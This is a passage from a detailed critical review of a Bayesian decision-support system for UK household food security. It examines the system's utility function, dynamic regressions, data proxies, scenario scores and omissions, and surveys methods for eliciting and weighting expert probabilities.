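Adding up one term per attribute is correct only if the attributes are value independent, meaning that the council cares how likely each outcome is but not which outcomes occur together. Suppose that under one policy, there is a 50% chance that health and education both turn out well and a 50% chance that both turn out badly. Under another, exactly one of them will turn out badly, and it is equally likely to be either. Each attribute has a 50% chance of a bad result under both policies, so a council with value-independent attributes would be indifferent between them. A council that especially wanted to avoid both turning out badly would prefer the second.

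Barons and colleagues say only that the assumption "appeared appropriate". It simplifies the work because the expected score is then the sum of the expected scores for each attribute, so nobody has to estimate how often poor health and poor schooling occur together. Dropping this assumption made the longer version of the free school meals score unwieldy.

The exponential terms also affect how the system scores risk. With c = 1, a value of 1 scores 0.63 and a value of 2 scores 0.86, so the second unit adds less than the first. When z measures something good and higher scores are better, this is the standard formula for a risk-averse decision-maker. But in the food-security system, z measures harm and lower scores are better. A certain harm of 1 scores 0.63, whereas an even chance of no harm or a harm of 2 scores 0.43. The gamble gets the better score, although the risk-averse council that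 Barons and colleagues have in mind would choose the certain harm. The difference matters little if the constants are small enough to make the curve almost straight, but readers cannot check this from the paper.

The version the team ran includes only two of the four attributes, health and education, weighted equally. According to the published paper, the team left out social unrest because it had not yet held the necessary elicitation sessions. In their 2020 preprint, Barons and colleagues instead wrote that no data were available. The team left cost for the council to weigh alongside the scores.

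### Proxies for health and education

The team measured health by the number of hospital admissions with malnutrition as a main or secondary diagnosis. Admissions with malnutrition as the main diagnosis rose from 391 in 2007–08 to 780 in 2017–18. The team also considered using deaths to which malnutrition contributed, but decided against it because malnutrition often accompanies cancer, dementia and digestive disease, so a rise in such deaths might only reflect an ageing population. The same objection seems to apply to admissions with malnutrition as a secondary diagnosis, which the team kept.

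The published paper defines the education proxy in two ways. In the main text, it is an index of the gap in test results between disadvantaged pupils and others at about ages 11 and 16. The index runs from 0 to 10, with higher values for wider gaps. In the appendix, the proxy is the percentage of pupils at the end of key stage 4, at about age 16, whom the Department for Education classes as disadvantaged. These are mainly pupils eligible for free school meals at some point in the previous six years, along with children who are or have been in care.

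The team probably used the percentage as its education proxy, rather than the gap index. The logarithms it plots for education lie between about −1.7 and −1.3, which correspond to shares of 18% to 27%. The appendix reports a gap index of 4.07 for 2010/11 and 3.66 for 2016/17, whose logarithms are about 1.4 and 1.3. The preprint also defines the proxy only as the percentage.

The choice matters because the two measures can move in opposite directions. The gap index measures how well disadvantaged pupils do at school, whereas the percentage measures the share of pupils who count as disadvantaged. If a government let more families claim free school meals, the percentage would rise and the system would record a harm, even if the meals improved the children's results. The definition of disadvantage can also change while children's lives stay the same. In 2015, midway through the period covered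 by the team's data, the department widened the category to include children adopted from care.

### Regressions whose coefficients drift

The system's equations form a multiregression dynamic model, a method that Catriona Queen and Jim Smith introduced in 1993. Smith also helped build the food-security system. Anacleto, Queen and Albers (2011), in *Multivariate forecasting of road traffic flows in the presence of heteroscedasticity*, apply the method to a motorway junction near Manchester. Where a road forks, they predict the traffic on one branch by multiplying the traffic just before the fork by the share of drivers who take that branch. The share changes over the day, and the model allows for this.

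In the food-security system, each variable has a regression on its parents in the graph. For food costs in year t, the equation is

food costsₜ = θ₀ₜ + θ₁ₜ × productionₜ + θ₂ₜ × importsₜ + θ₃ₜ × energyₜ + error

The coefficients θ have a subscript t because they can differ from year to year. In the simplest form of the model, each one equals last year's value plus a small random change. An ordinary regression would assume, for example, that a pound of income had the same effect on health in 2018 as in 2008.

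The model forecasts each year's value and then corrects the coefficients according to the error. The invented example below shows one update, for the effect of oil prices on energy prices. It measures both as points above a base level and leaves out the constant to keep the arithmetic short.

1. Last year's estimate was that one point on oil adds 0.4 points to energy, with a variance of 0.0085.
2. The effect may have drifted since then, so the analyst divides the variance by a discount factor of 0.85, which increases it to 0.01.
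3. Oil is 10 points above its base this year, so the forecast for energy is 10 × 0.4 = 4 points. Its variance is 10² × 0.01 + 1 = 2, where the 1 is the variance of the error term.
4. Energy turns out to be 6 points above its base, so the forecast was 2 points too low.
5. The correction is the forecast error multiplied by 10 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.05. The new estimate is 0.4 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.5, and its variance is 0.01 − 0.05² × 2 = 0.005.

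This year's observation alone would suggest an effect of 6 / 10 = 0.6. The update moves the estimate halfway from 0.4 to 0.6, because half of the forecast's variance came from uncertainty about the effect and half from random error.

The discount factor controls how quickly older data lose weight in the model. At a factor of 1, the coefficients never change and old data count as much as new data. At 0.85, the weight of a year's data falls by 15% each year. By 2018, the data from 2008 count only about a fifth as much as the latest data, and all eleven years together carry the weight of about five and a half recent ones. That is very little data for estimating the five coefficients in the household income equation.

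A second discount factor, of 0.95, lets the size of the random errors change over time. In the example, the squared forecast error was 4, twice the forecast variance of 2. If the previous error variance estimate of 1 was based on the equivalent of ten years of data, the new estimate would be about 1.1.

The team tried several combinations of the two factors and used Bayes factors to choose between them. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the observed data. The team used the chosen pair for every equation to limit the number of settings.

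The best-fitting combination was 0.85 for the first factor and 0.95 for the second. The log Bayes factor for 0.85 over 0.90 was about 30, and the usual guideline treats 5 as very strong evidence. However, 0.85 was the lowest value the team tried, so a lower one might have fitted better. That would mean that the effects of income and prices change even faster than the team assumed, and that past years are a weaker guide to what a policy will do. Choosing 0.95 over 0.99 for the second factor made almost no difference, with a log Bayes factor of about 0.4.

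Updating each equation requires only the data for its own variable and that variable's parents. If the coefficients of different equations are independent at the start, they stay independent as long as every variable is observed every year. This gives the system the panel independence the theory requires.

The same kind of model can be used to find a graph from data. Costa, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Searching Multiregression Dynamic Models of Resting-State fMRI Networks Using Integer Programming*, searched all possible graphs of eleven brain regions for the one that best explained scans of people at rest. The food-security team relied on experts instead, because it wanted arrows that officials could explain and defend, and because complete data on a whole food system are rare.

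### Eleven years of national data

The data are yearly figures for seventeen variables from 2008 to 2018, mostly from the Office for National Statistics. The team used these 187 numbers to estimate 41 coefficients, each of which can change every year.

The nine panels were only proposed, so the team wrote all the equations itself as plausible substitutes for the models that panels would supply. For example, the weather panel's equation is only an average number of frost days that drifts from year to year. The team described the system as a proof of concept and published its data and code, so others can replace these equations with better ones.

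An earlier model of the British sugar supply suggests what a real panel could add. Barons and two colleagues built it as a network of twenty variables, including Brazilian weather, world prices and British beet production. Ben Richardson, an expert on the Brazilian sugar market at Warwick, supplied the probabilities. When the analysts assumed a geopolitical disruption that made oil very expensive, the probability of a "very high" British sugar price rose from 18% to 28% by the fifteenth year. The published food-security system has no separate variable for sugar or any other food, and no node for pollinators, which the team had studied closely.

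Some of the data also only loosely match what they represent. Access to credit is represented by households' net lending as a share of GDP, which is closer to measuring how much they save than whether a poor family can borrow. Food production is represented by a price index, not a quantity. Food costs combine the price indices of nine food groups. The values the team plots, between about 800 and 950, are what one would get by adding nine indices of around 100, in which case eggs count as much as meat. The health and education figures cover England, and none of the data are specific to Warwickshire.

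Barons and colleagues report that the data verified all the relationships that the experts had drawn. Higher incomes went with fewer malnutrition admissions, and higher food costs went with more. The evidence on education is weaker, since the effect of income on it was mostly either not significant or negative. (A negative effect is the expected one if the proxy is the share of disadvantaged pupils.)

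A good fit to eleven data points is weak evidence for a causal graph. Prices, incomes and hospital admissions all changed steadily after the 2008 financial crisis, and variables that trend together fit each other well whether or not one causes another. Letting the coefficients change over time makes a good fit even easier to get. In their account of the elicitation, Barons and colleagues recommend a harder test, which is to forecast each year from the data for earlier years and compare the forecast with what happened. The published paper shows how closely the model fits the years used to build it, but does not report this test.

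To score a policy, the team sets the variable that the policy changes, such as food costs, to its new value. It leaves the variables upstream unchanged and uses the equations to simulate those downstream, each after its parents. Because the utility function is curved, the team calculates the utility of each simulated outcome and then averages the results, rather than calculating the utility of the average outcomes.

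## The scores the food-security system gave, and what it left out

Barons and colleagues used their system to compare four scenarios. In the first, every variable stays at its observed value. In the second, food costs rise by 25%, as they might after a political shock such as Brexit. In the third, a subsidy cuts food costs by 25%. The fourth combines a 15% cut in food costs with a 15% rise in household income, through a package of economic, welfare and incentive measures. The utility function counts harms, so a lower score is better.

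| Scenario | Expected utility score | Compared with no change | Standardised median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.2400 | – | 2 |
| Food costs up 25% | 0.2808 | 17% worse | 2.4 |
| Food costs down 25% | 0.2091 | 13% better | 1.6 |
| Food costs down 15%, income up 15% | 0.2232 | 7% better | 1.7 |

The last column comes from a simpler chart that the team suggests for decision-makers with less technical expertise. The chart divides the median of each scenario's simulated results by the median for no change. The baseline is 2, apparently because the chart sets health and education to 1 each and adds them. Both columns of scores rank the scenarios in the same order.

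The team shows the spread of each score only in a boxplot, on a scale from about 0.15 to 0.35, without giving figures. The baseline has the smallest spread, as expected, because a scenario multiplies the uncertainty about an effect by the size of the change. For example, if one extra point on the food-cost index raised a harm by 0.08%, give or take 0.04% (invented figures), a 225-point rise would increase the harm by about 18%, give or take 9%. With no change in food costs, this source of uncertainty disappears.

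The scenarios share the same uncertain effects, so their ranking can be reliable even when their boxes overlap. If the true effect of food costs is weaker than the estimate, it is weaker in every scenario. A council would learn more from the share of simulations in which the third scenario beats the fourth, but the team does not report it.

### Why cheaper food came first

Surprisingly, the system ranked the third scenario, a 25% cut in food costs, above the fourth, which combined a 15% cut with a 15% rise in income. A household that spends £4,000 of a £20,000 income on food would save £1,000 under the third scenario. Under the fourth, it would save £600 and receive an extra £3,000 in income. Even a household that spent its whole income on food would gain more from the fourth. Cheaper food might improve diets more than the same amount of cash, because people buy more of what has become cheaper,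 but it would have to improve them several times more to explain the ranking.

Judging by the system's own scores, the rise in income seems to have achieved almost nothing. A 25% cut in food costs lowers the score by 0.0309, so a 15% cut should lower it by about three-fifths of that, to roughly 0.2215. The fourth scenario adds higher incomes to a 15% cut and scores 0.2232, which is slightly worse. On the standardised medians, higher incomes seem to help a little, since a 15% cut alone should give about 1.76 and the fourth scenario has 1.7.

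One reason is that the system's income variable is average disposable income per person minus average spending, which is closer to what people save than to what they earn. Its plotted values lie between £0 and £3,000, so a 15% rise is at most £450 and probably much less. Setting income directly may also have replaced the gain in income that cheaper food would have brought by lowering the cost of living. Barons and colleagues do not say how they handled this.

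The fitted effects of income are also weak. The team plots a 95% interval for each effect in each year but does not count the years in which the intervals include zero. The effect of income on education was mostly insignificant or negative, whereas the effect of food costs was mostly positive.

The education proxy may account for nearly the whole score. The team says that it weighted health and education equally, but the two proxies are on very different scales. The education proxy is the share of pupils who are disadvantaged, about a quarter, while the plotted health values correspond to between 5 and 12 hospital admissions per 100,000 people. If the constants in both exponential terms were 1, the health term would add only about 0.0001 to the score. A disadvantaged share of 27.4%, close to the top of the plotted range, would then give the baseline score of 0.24 from education alone, since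 1 − exp(−0.274) = 0.24. The team may have chosen constants that balance the two proxies, but the health constant would have to be over a thousand times larger than the education constant.

If education does dominate, the ranking depends on the model's implausible prediction that cutting food costs would reduce the number of disadvantaged pupils. Pupils count as disadvantaged mostly because of past eligibility for free school meals, which depends on their family's benefits and earnings, not on the price of food. A cut in food costs could hardly change that record. Food costs and the disadvantaged share probably just happened to rise and fall together over the eleven years of data.

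The two 25% scenarios also lie outside those data. The food-cost index stayed between about 800 and 950 from 2008 to 2018, so a 25% change from around 900 would take it to about 675 or 1,125. The equations assume, without any observations to support it, that the effect per point is the same at those levels.

### Scenarios without a measure behind them

Each scenario sets food costs or income to a new value, and the system works out the consequences. A county council could not choose to make any of these changes, and the system has no node for the measures that would cause them. A 25% subsidy therefore cuts food costs by exactly 25% in the system, although in practice some shops might keep part of the money.

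The subsidy is also free in the model. Tax affects household income in the graph, but food costs do not affect tax, so taxes stay at their baseline values even though the government pays for a quarter of the nation's food.

The system as it stands would not help an English council choose between vouchers and benefits advice. Someone would first have to estimate how much each measure would change average income or food costs, and the change from a scheme that reaches a few thousand families would be close to zero.

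### The preprint's fifth scenario

In the 2020 preprint, Barons and colleagues scored a fifth scenario, an agricultural policy that reduces "the output of food production (related to prices)" by 25%. Its score was 0.2161, better than the scores for no change and the combined package. If the variable were a quantity of food, this result would imply that farms could improve food security by growing less.

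The variable measures the prices that food producers charge. The preprint's appendix describes it only as the output of food products, but the published appendix calls it producer price inflation, and its chart is labelled as a price index, with values between about 95 and 115. A fall in producer prices should make food cheaper in the shops, so the direction of the result is reasonable, but the scenario is wrongly described as a fall in production.

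The size of the effect is more doubtful. The fifth scenario improves the score by 0.0239, over three-quarters of what a 25% cut in shop prices achieves. Shop prices also cover imports, transport and the shops' own costs, so a 25% fall in British producer prices would probably lower them by less than this implies. The fall would also take the index below 90, again outside the range of the data. And lower producer prices would reduce the incomes of farmers and food workers, an effect the graph has no arrow for.

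The mix-up illustrates a risk for systems with many panels. Barons and colleagues warn that analysts must match one panel's outputs precisely to what the next panel needs. If a farming panel began to report tonnes instead of prices and the food-cost panel kept its old coefficient for prices, the system would score a failed harvest as an improvement.

The published paper leaves out the fifth scenario without explanation. The other four scores are identical to four decimal places in the two versions, even though the definition of the tax variable changed. The preprint defines it as a tax on income or corporate profits, while the published paper defines it as the difference between household income before and after tax. Either the team corrected only the description, or the tax figures make no difference to these scores.

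### Which omissions could change the ranking

The utility function has no cost term, and this is the omission most likely to change the ranking. The third scenario, a 25% subsidy, scores 0.0309 more than no change and 0.0141 more than the fourth scenario, the combined package. It would lose its lead if a cost term closed either gap. At an invented rate of 0.002 points lost per £1 billion spent, the subsidy would beat no change only if it cost less than about £15 billion, and would beat the combined package only if it cost at most £7 billion more than the package.

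Leaving out social unrest is less likely to matter. The team gave two reasons for omitting it. The preprint's reason, a lack of data, is the odder of the two, because both versions note that the police collect data on riots. Unrest would probably rise with food prices, so including it would widen the gaps between the first three scenarios without changing their order. It could affect the choice between the third and fourth if people are angrier about low incomes than about high prices.

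The chance of a food riot in Britain is small, according to Barons and colleagues, but the average hides this rare and very bad outcome. For *Potential Pathways and Solutions to Acute Food System Crisis in the UK* (2026), Bridle, Smith and colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts about how a crisis could start. According to UKRI's summary of their findings, *New report reveals how a major food crisis might happen* (2026), food shocks could in the worst case destroy public trust in government to the point of civil unrest. A council worried about such cases would want to see the worst outcomes under each policy as well as the average, for example by using the conditional value-at-risk measure.

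A direct measure of food insecurity could easily reverse the order of the third and fourth scenarios. The fourth gives up ten percentage points of the cut in food costs in return for a 15% rise in income. It ranks first if a 1% rise in income reduces food insecurity by more than two-thirds as much as a 1% fall in food costs. Surveys suggest that income matters a great deal. In an earlier wave of its survey, the Food Standards Agency found that 43% of people with household incomes below £19,000 were food insecure, compared with 4% in a higher income group. Some of that gap comes from other differences between the groups, such as health and age, so it overstates the effect of extra income. But the gap is still a much stronger signal than the one in the system's education equation.

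The system also treats the country as one average household. Suppose one policy gives everybody £100 a year, a second gives £1,000 to each of the poorest tenth, and a third gives £1,000 to each of the richest tenth. All three raise average income by £100, so the policies get the same score if people save the money. Besides affecting the order of the four scenarios, this omission prevents the system from scoring targeted policies, which include most council schemes.

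Targeting matters because food insecurity varies so much between groups. In the same wave of the Food Standards Agency's survey, 30% of people aged 16 to 24 were food insecure, compared with 5% of those aged 75 and over. According to DWP, only 55% of households on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, had high food security in 2024 to 2025, compared with 85% of all households. Since 91% of households were food secure, if all households bought the same amount of food, a general subsidy would spend about 91p of every £1 on people who did not need it.

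Differences between counties are a smaller problem for the ranking, but they make the size of any benefit uncertain. DWP found that 85% of households were food secure in Inner London and 95% in the South West. The system's figures for health and education cover the whole of England, so Warwickshire's councillors would have to assume that their county was typical. They could replace at least one of these figures, since the Department for Education publishes attainment data for local areas.

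The missing link from frost days to food production does not affect this ranking, because the scenarios that change food costs set them directly. The link would matter if the council wanted to score a measure for coping with crop failure, such as a reserve stock of food.

Researchers discovered some omissions only when they talked to people who had experienced food insecurity. Monash University's *Designing Decision Support Systems to address Food Insecurity* describes a follow-up project by Martine Barons and Monash researcher Sue Kleve. They mapped the causes of food insecurity again with policymakers, front-line workers and people with direct experience in Warwickshire and in Cardinia Shire, near Melbourne. They concluded that the cost of living has to include cooking equipment, and they defined a minimum standard for it. Distance to food shops and the availability of transport mattered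 more in Australia than in the UK.

Accounting for cooking equipment could change the ranking of real policies. A family without a working cooker gains little from cheaper vegetables, and might gain more from a one-off grant. Neither the literature search nor the twelve council departments had put equipment in the graph. There may be other gaps. In *Food Decisions*, a set of 2015 workshop slides, Barons warned that some effects of intervening in the food system may be impossible to foresee.

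### The team's replies

Barons and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. Their main reply is that the system is a proof of concept, which is a fair answer to complaints about individual equations, since real panels would replace them. The exercise shows that a team can turn agreed beliefs and public data into one score per scenario. The team does not claim, and the exercise does not show, that the scores are good enough to act on.

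They also point out that a formal graph lets people trace where a score came from, discuss it and change it. For example, outsiders can find the weakness of the income variable only because the team published its equations and definitions. The same flaw hidden in a consultant's spreadsheet would be much harder to correct.

The team defends leaving cost out of the scores by saying that councils already calculate it and can weigh it against the scores afterwards. They add that some benefits arrive after the financial year in which the council pays, which is a matter for discussion. Weighing cost afterwards works if one option is both cheaper and better. Otherwise the council has to decide how many pounds a 0.03 improvement in the score is worth, and the score's unit has no everyday meaning. The team had already elicited a constant for converting cost into the score, so they could have shown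 the ranking with and without cost.

Their last reply is that new surveys, such as Food and You, will make the system more accurate and better at telling policies apart. That is probably true for income, for reasons the next part explains, but new surveys do not help with a subsidy that costs nothing or a scheme the system cannot represent.

Barons and colleagues do not report whether the ranking would change with a different weighting of health and education, a different discount factor or the removal of a doubtful arrow. No one seems to have compared the model's forecasts with what happened after 2018, either. The code and data are public, so an analyst could easily enter the actual food costs and incomes for each later year, predict malnutrition admissions and the disadvantaged share, and compare the predictions with the published figures. Those years include the pandemic and the jump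 in food prices that followed the invasion of Ukraine, so the comparison would test the equations far outside the range of the original data. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, since it changed hospital admissions for reasons unrelated to food.

### The measure that was missing

The UK now has the direct measure that the team lacked. DWP has asked about food security in its annual survey since 2019–20, and the Food Standards Agency has run eleven waves of Food and You 2 since July 2020. That survey is now annual, which matches the system's yearly step. The Food Foundation runs a shorter, more frequent poll, and in June 2026 it again found that about one household in eight was food insecure.

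The team's equations would give different effects depending on which official survey it used. In the DWP survey, food insecurity rose from 8% of households in 2019 to 2020 to 10% in 2022 to 2024, then fell to 9%. In Food and You 2, it rose from 16% of people in 2020 to 21% in 2025. Overall, the first measure rose by about an eighth and the second by almost a third. Prices and incomes were the same in both cases, so a regression on the second series would attribute much larger effects to them.

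Neither series is long enough for the team's method anyway. DWP has published six annual figures and advises caution with two of them because of the pandemic. The original model was already short of data with eleven years.

The household records are far more useful than the averages calculated from them. Each year's DWP data set includes each household's income, benefits, housing, disability and food security, and researchers can download an anonymised version. An analyst could use these records to fill in a conditional probability table for food insecurity given income and household type, which would allow the system to score targeted policies. DWP has also replaced people's own reports of their benefits with administrative records, starting with the 2021 to 2022 data, so the benefit figures are now more accurate.

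Food prices change over time much more than they differ between households, so these records provide a lot of information about income but little about prices. The hidden causes that distorted the invented grant example are still present, because people on low incomes differ from others in many ways. About 28% of the households that DWP approached took part, and the others may be worse off. DWP also says its data are not suitable for analysis below regional level, so Warwickshire would still need its own survey.

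In the United States, by contrast, the Trump administration cancelled the national food security survey in September 2025, after thirty years (Douglas, 2026, *Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder*, Reuters). A tax and spending law had just tightened the rules for food stamps, and 4.7 million people, about 11% of participants, have since lost them. Such a large cut in support for poor households could show how income affects food insecurity, but the main survey for measuring the result is gone. In September 2026, the campaign group Bread for the World published *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data*, which argues for bringing the annual report back. At the end of November, Malveaux (2026), in *Gratitude Is Not a Food Policy*, still described the survey as discontinued. The British system drew part of its evidence from American research, which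 will now become out of date.

No later version of the household system with new scores appears to have been published. Related work has covered other subjects. *Where the Bee Sucks* (2022) applies a similar kind of network to strategies for protecting pollinating insects, and *A Decision Support System for Sustainable Agriculture and Food Loss Reduction* (Barons, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) covers farming under uncertain agricultural policy. The project with Monash University came closest to an update. Its findings already inform how Cardinia Shire evaluates its food strategy, but Monash's account gives no policy scores.

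## How good are the probabilities that experts supply?

The coefficients in the UK food-security system were estimated from eleven years of national data. But many policy graphs need numbers that nobody has recorded, so their builders ask experts for them. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites a review of networks for assessing environmental risk. Of the 69 networks with a stated source for their probabilities, 18 used expert judgement alone and another 41 combined it with data.

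An ordinary meeting is a poor way to get probabilities from experts. People defer to the most senior or persuasive person in the room, rely on whatever comes to mind first, and use the same word for different things. Elicitation protocols are designed to limit these problems.

### Estimating twice

The IDEA protocol takes its name from four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In practice it works like this:

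1. The analysts word each question precisely and send the experts background reading.
2. Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate. Asking in this order stops the best estimate from anchoring the other two.
3. A facilitator shows everyone's answers on a graph without names, and the experts explain their reasoning.
4. Each expert privately answers again. They do not have to agree.
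5. The analysts combine the second answers with a formula.

The protocol's developers tested it in a year-long forecasting tournament. *A structured expert judgement elicitation approach* (Kleve and Barons, 2021) reports that, in tests on questions with known answers, discussion tended to move experts closer to the truth.

### Weighting experts by their answers

The formula in the last step can weight experts equally or unequally. The best-known way of setting unequal weights is the Classical Model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke published in 1991. Experts answer extra calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which together provide a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time and a middle value that is as likely to be too high as too low.

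Suppose three experts each answer 20 calibration questions (all figures are invented). If an expert is perfectly calibrated, about one of the 20 true values should fall below the expert's range, nine between the bottom of the range and the middle value, nine between the middle value and the top, and one above the range.

| Expert | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Accuracy score | Information score | Weight |
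| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0 |

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, end up at least this far from the ideal pattern. To find it, the analyst calculates

2 × 20 × Σ s ln(s/p)

where s is the share of true values in each of the four parts and p is the ideal share. This gives 0.89 for A, 3.96 for B and 9.30 for C. The analyst then looks up each result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

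Experts who give narrower ranges get a higher information score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their information and accuracy scores, and analysts often exclude anyone whose accuracy score is below 0.05. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but seven of the 20 true values fall outside them, so C gets no weight.

If A, B and C put the probability of food insecurity in a group of households at 12%, 24% and 30%, the weighted average is 0.68 × 12 + 0.32 × 24 ≈ 16%. With equal weights, the average is 22%.

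Experts cannot do well by giving very wide ranges. An expert whose ranges contained all 20 true values would get an accuracy score of only 0.24, because about two should have fallen outside, and would also get a low information score. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* that the chi-square approximation is not very accurate with the usual number of questions. The weights are therefore less precise than two decimal places suggest.

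### Household food security in Victoria

Kleve and Barons used IDEA to fill one table for a planned food-security system in the Australian state of Victoria. Food security had four levels, from high to very low, and three parents: household income (three levels), food cost (two) and physical access to shops (two). The twelve combinations of the parents' levels and the four levels of food security made 48 questions. Each had the form "out of 100 people with low income, good access and cheap food, how many will have very low food security?"

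Sixteen specialists received invitations and nine accepted, but four withdrew at short notice, leaving five to meet for one day. The calibration questions came from an Australian household survey whose data were not yet public, so they were unusually close to the questions that mattered. Kleve and Barons used the answers to weight the experts. After the discussion, some experts changed their estimates considerably and many narrowed their ranges, which shows more confidence but not necessarily more accuracy.

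Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025) reused the table in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* and found that income was by far the strongest of the three influences. This fits the British survey evidence better than the UK system's weak income effects do.

But the experts estimate what they would observe among people with low incomes, not what would happen if somebody changed those incomes. Their estimates include the effects of shared causes such as ill health, so a council that used the table to score a cash grant could overestimate the grant's effect. The calibration questions would not reveal this, because they come from a survey and experts score well on them by knowing the observed rates.

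The levels are also coarse. "Low" income meant less than AU$859 a week after adjusting for household size, which seems to cover nearly half of households. Analysts cannot use such a table to score a scheme for the poorest tenth.

### Pollinating insects

The UK food-security team had used IDEA earlier, to study pollinating insects. In *Assessment of the response of pollinator abundance to environmental pressures*, Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2018) asked experts for the probability of good numbers of honey bees, other bees and hover flies, given average or unusual weather, a supportive or unsupportive environment, and good or poor control of the varroa mite, a parasite of honey bees. The experts had to supply only 16 of the 32 values in the tables, because each of the others is one minus a value they supplied. The team reduced every variable to two levels to finish in the time available,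 which kept the tables small.

Some of the combined estimates for honey bees were as follows, with lowest and highest plausible values in brackets.

| Environment | Weather | Mite control good | Mite control poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supportive | Average | 0.77 (0.57–0.89) | 0.27 (0.16–0.45) |
| Supportive | Unusual | 0.52 (0.29–0.76) | 0.24 (0.13–0.44) |
| Unsupportive | Average | 0.38 (0.21–0.59) | 0.14 (0.07–0.29) |
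| Unsupportive | Unusual | 0.33 (0.15–0.51) | 0.11 (0.05–0.23) |

Barons and colleagues concluded that better mite control should be a priority for honey bees. The top row strongly supports this, since the two ranges do not overlap. But only 20% of the UK's environment counted as supportive in the study. In the other 80%, good control still more than doubles the probability, but the ranges overlap, so the size of the benefit is much less certain.

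Ten of the experts completed the calibration exercise. Their scores did not differ significantly, so the team weighted the experts equally. They may still have differed in skill, because a small set of questions can reveal only large differences. The team drew its questions from seven papers that journals had accepted but not yet published, and found it very hard to get questions close to the subject. The experts who discussed the answers by Skype felt unqualified to judge three of the questions, but leaving those out did not significantly change the scores.

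### Food prices after Brexit

Some expert judgements are forecasts, which people can later compare with events. In July 2018, Barons and Aspinall asked ten specialists how the prices of ten types of food would change by June 2020 (*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, 2020). The experts had to assume that Britain would leave the European Union on 29 March 2019, either with a deal that kept trade much as it was or with no deal. Recruitment was again difficult. Three rounds of invitations produced only six outside experts, two of whom withdrew, and academic colleagues filled the other places.

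Barons and Aspinall weighted the experts' answers with the Classical Model, using calibration questions on past food prices. They then combined the ten foods into the basket that official inflation statistics use.

| | Deal: median change | Deal: 90% interval | No deal: median change | No deal: 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk, cheese and eggs | +6% | −9% to +20% | +23% | −5% to +82% |
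| Meat | +6% | −10% to +29% | +18% | −11% to +80% |
| Vegetables | +3% | −10% to +20% | +9% | −18% to +63% |
| Whole food basket | +6.1% | −3% to +17% | +22.5% | +1% to +52% |

The panel's no-deal median is close to the 25% rise that the UK food-security system scored as a possible result of a shock such as Brexit. The system used a single figure, but the panel's range was very wide.

The basket's range depends partly on correlations between food prices, which Barons and Aspinall set from their own knowledge at 0.75 for fruit and vegetables and 0.4 for meat and milk. These correlations matter a great deal, because extreme totals are more likely when prices rise together. Under no deal, the average rise in the basket is 24%, but it is 8.6% if meat is at the bottom of its range and 44% if meat is at the top, partly because other prices move with it.

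Neither scenario had happened by June 2020. Britain left on 31 January 2020, ten months later than the experts had to assume, and the old trading rules stayed in force until the end of that year. Food prices had risen by only a few per cent since the experts met. That rise is within the deal interval and just within the no-deal interval, so it does little to test either forecast.

Checking the forecasts against later prices is no easier, because a trade deal took effect in January 2021, in the middle of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine followed a year later. *An Odd Crisis*, a paper on the pandemic and UK food prices, describes how new trade barriers and a weaker pound could push prices up while weak commodity prices pulled them down. The experts had to assume that exchange rates would stay as they were in 2018, so a fair check would also have to remove the effect of later changes in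 exchange rates. Nobody can check the no-deal forecast, because there was a deal. Even a clean comparison would provide only ten results, and these would be weak evidence about calibration because food prices move together.

### Does weighting experts improve the answers?

Individual studies are too small to show whether performance weights are worth the effort, so researchers have pooled studies that used the Classical Model. Rongen and colleagues made the newest comparison in 2025, with 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on four of their five measures of accuracy. The fifth was a score that missed important biases in their simulations. They also checked weights based on one measure against the other measures, so the result does not depend on evaluating weights with the same measure used to set them.

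An expert who happened to do well on a set of questions will also look good when the analyst tests the weights on the same set. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights won in 32 of 33 studies when tested on the questions used to set them. New outcomes to test them on are rarely available, so researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Rongen and colleagues report that performance weights gave narrower ranges in these tests without losing accuracy. Other researchers found that randomly swapping answers between experts in the same study significantly affected the experts' scores, so the differences between experts are not just luck.

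The gain is larger for forecasts that consist of a single number. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, took the average of the experts' middle values as their baseline. Cooke and colleagues found that the following methods improved on it:

| Method | Improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Average the experts' whole distributions equally, then take the middle value | 29% |
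| Average the experts' middle values with performance weights | 43% |
| Average the whole distributions with performance weights, then take the middle value | 58% |

The 29% gain does not require calibration questions, because the distributions show how sure each expert is. For example, one expert might expect food prices to rise by 10%, with a range of 9% to 11%, while another expects 30%, with a range of 5% to 60%. Averaging their middle values gives 20%, but averaging their distributions gives a middle value of about 10.8%, because the confident expert has most of the influence. This is an improvement only if that expert's confidence is justified, which calibration questions help the analyst judge.

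Overall, the evidence favours performance weights when good calibration questions exist. Cooke, who invented the method, co-authored most of these comparisons, so more tests by independent teams would help. The evidence also mainly covers uncertain quantities, such as prices, rather than the conditional probabilities in a network's tables. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding.

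### Why the tables grow so fast

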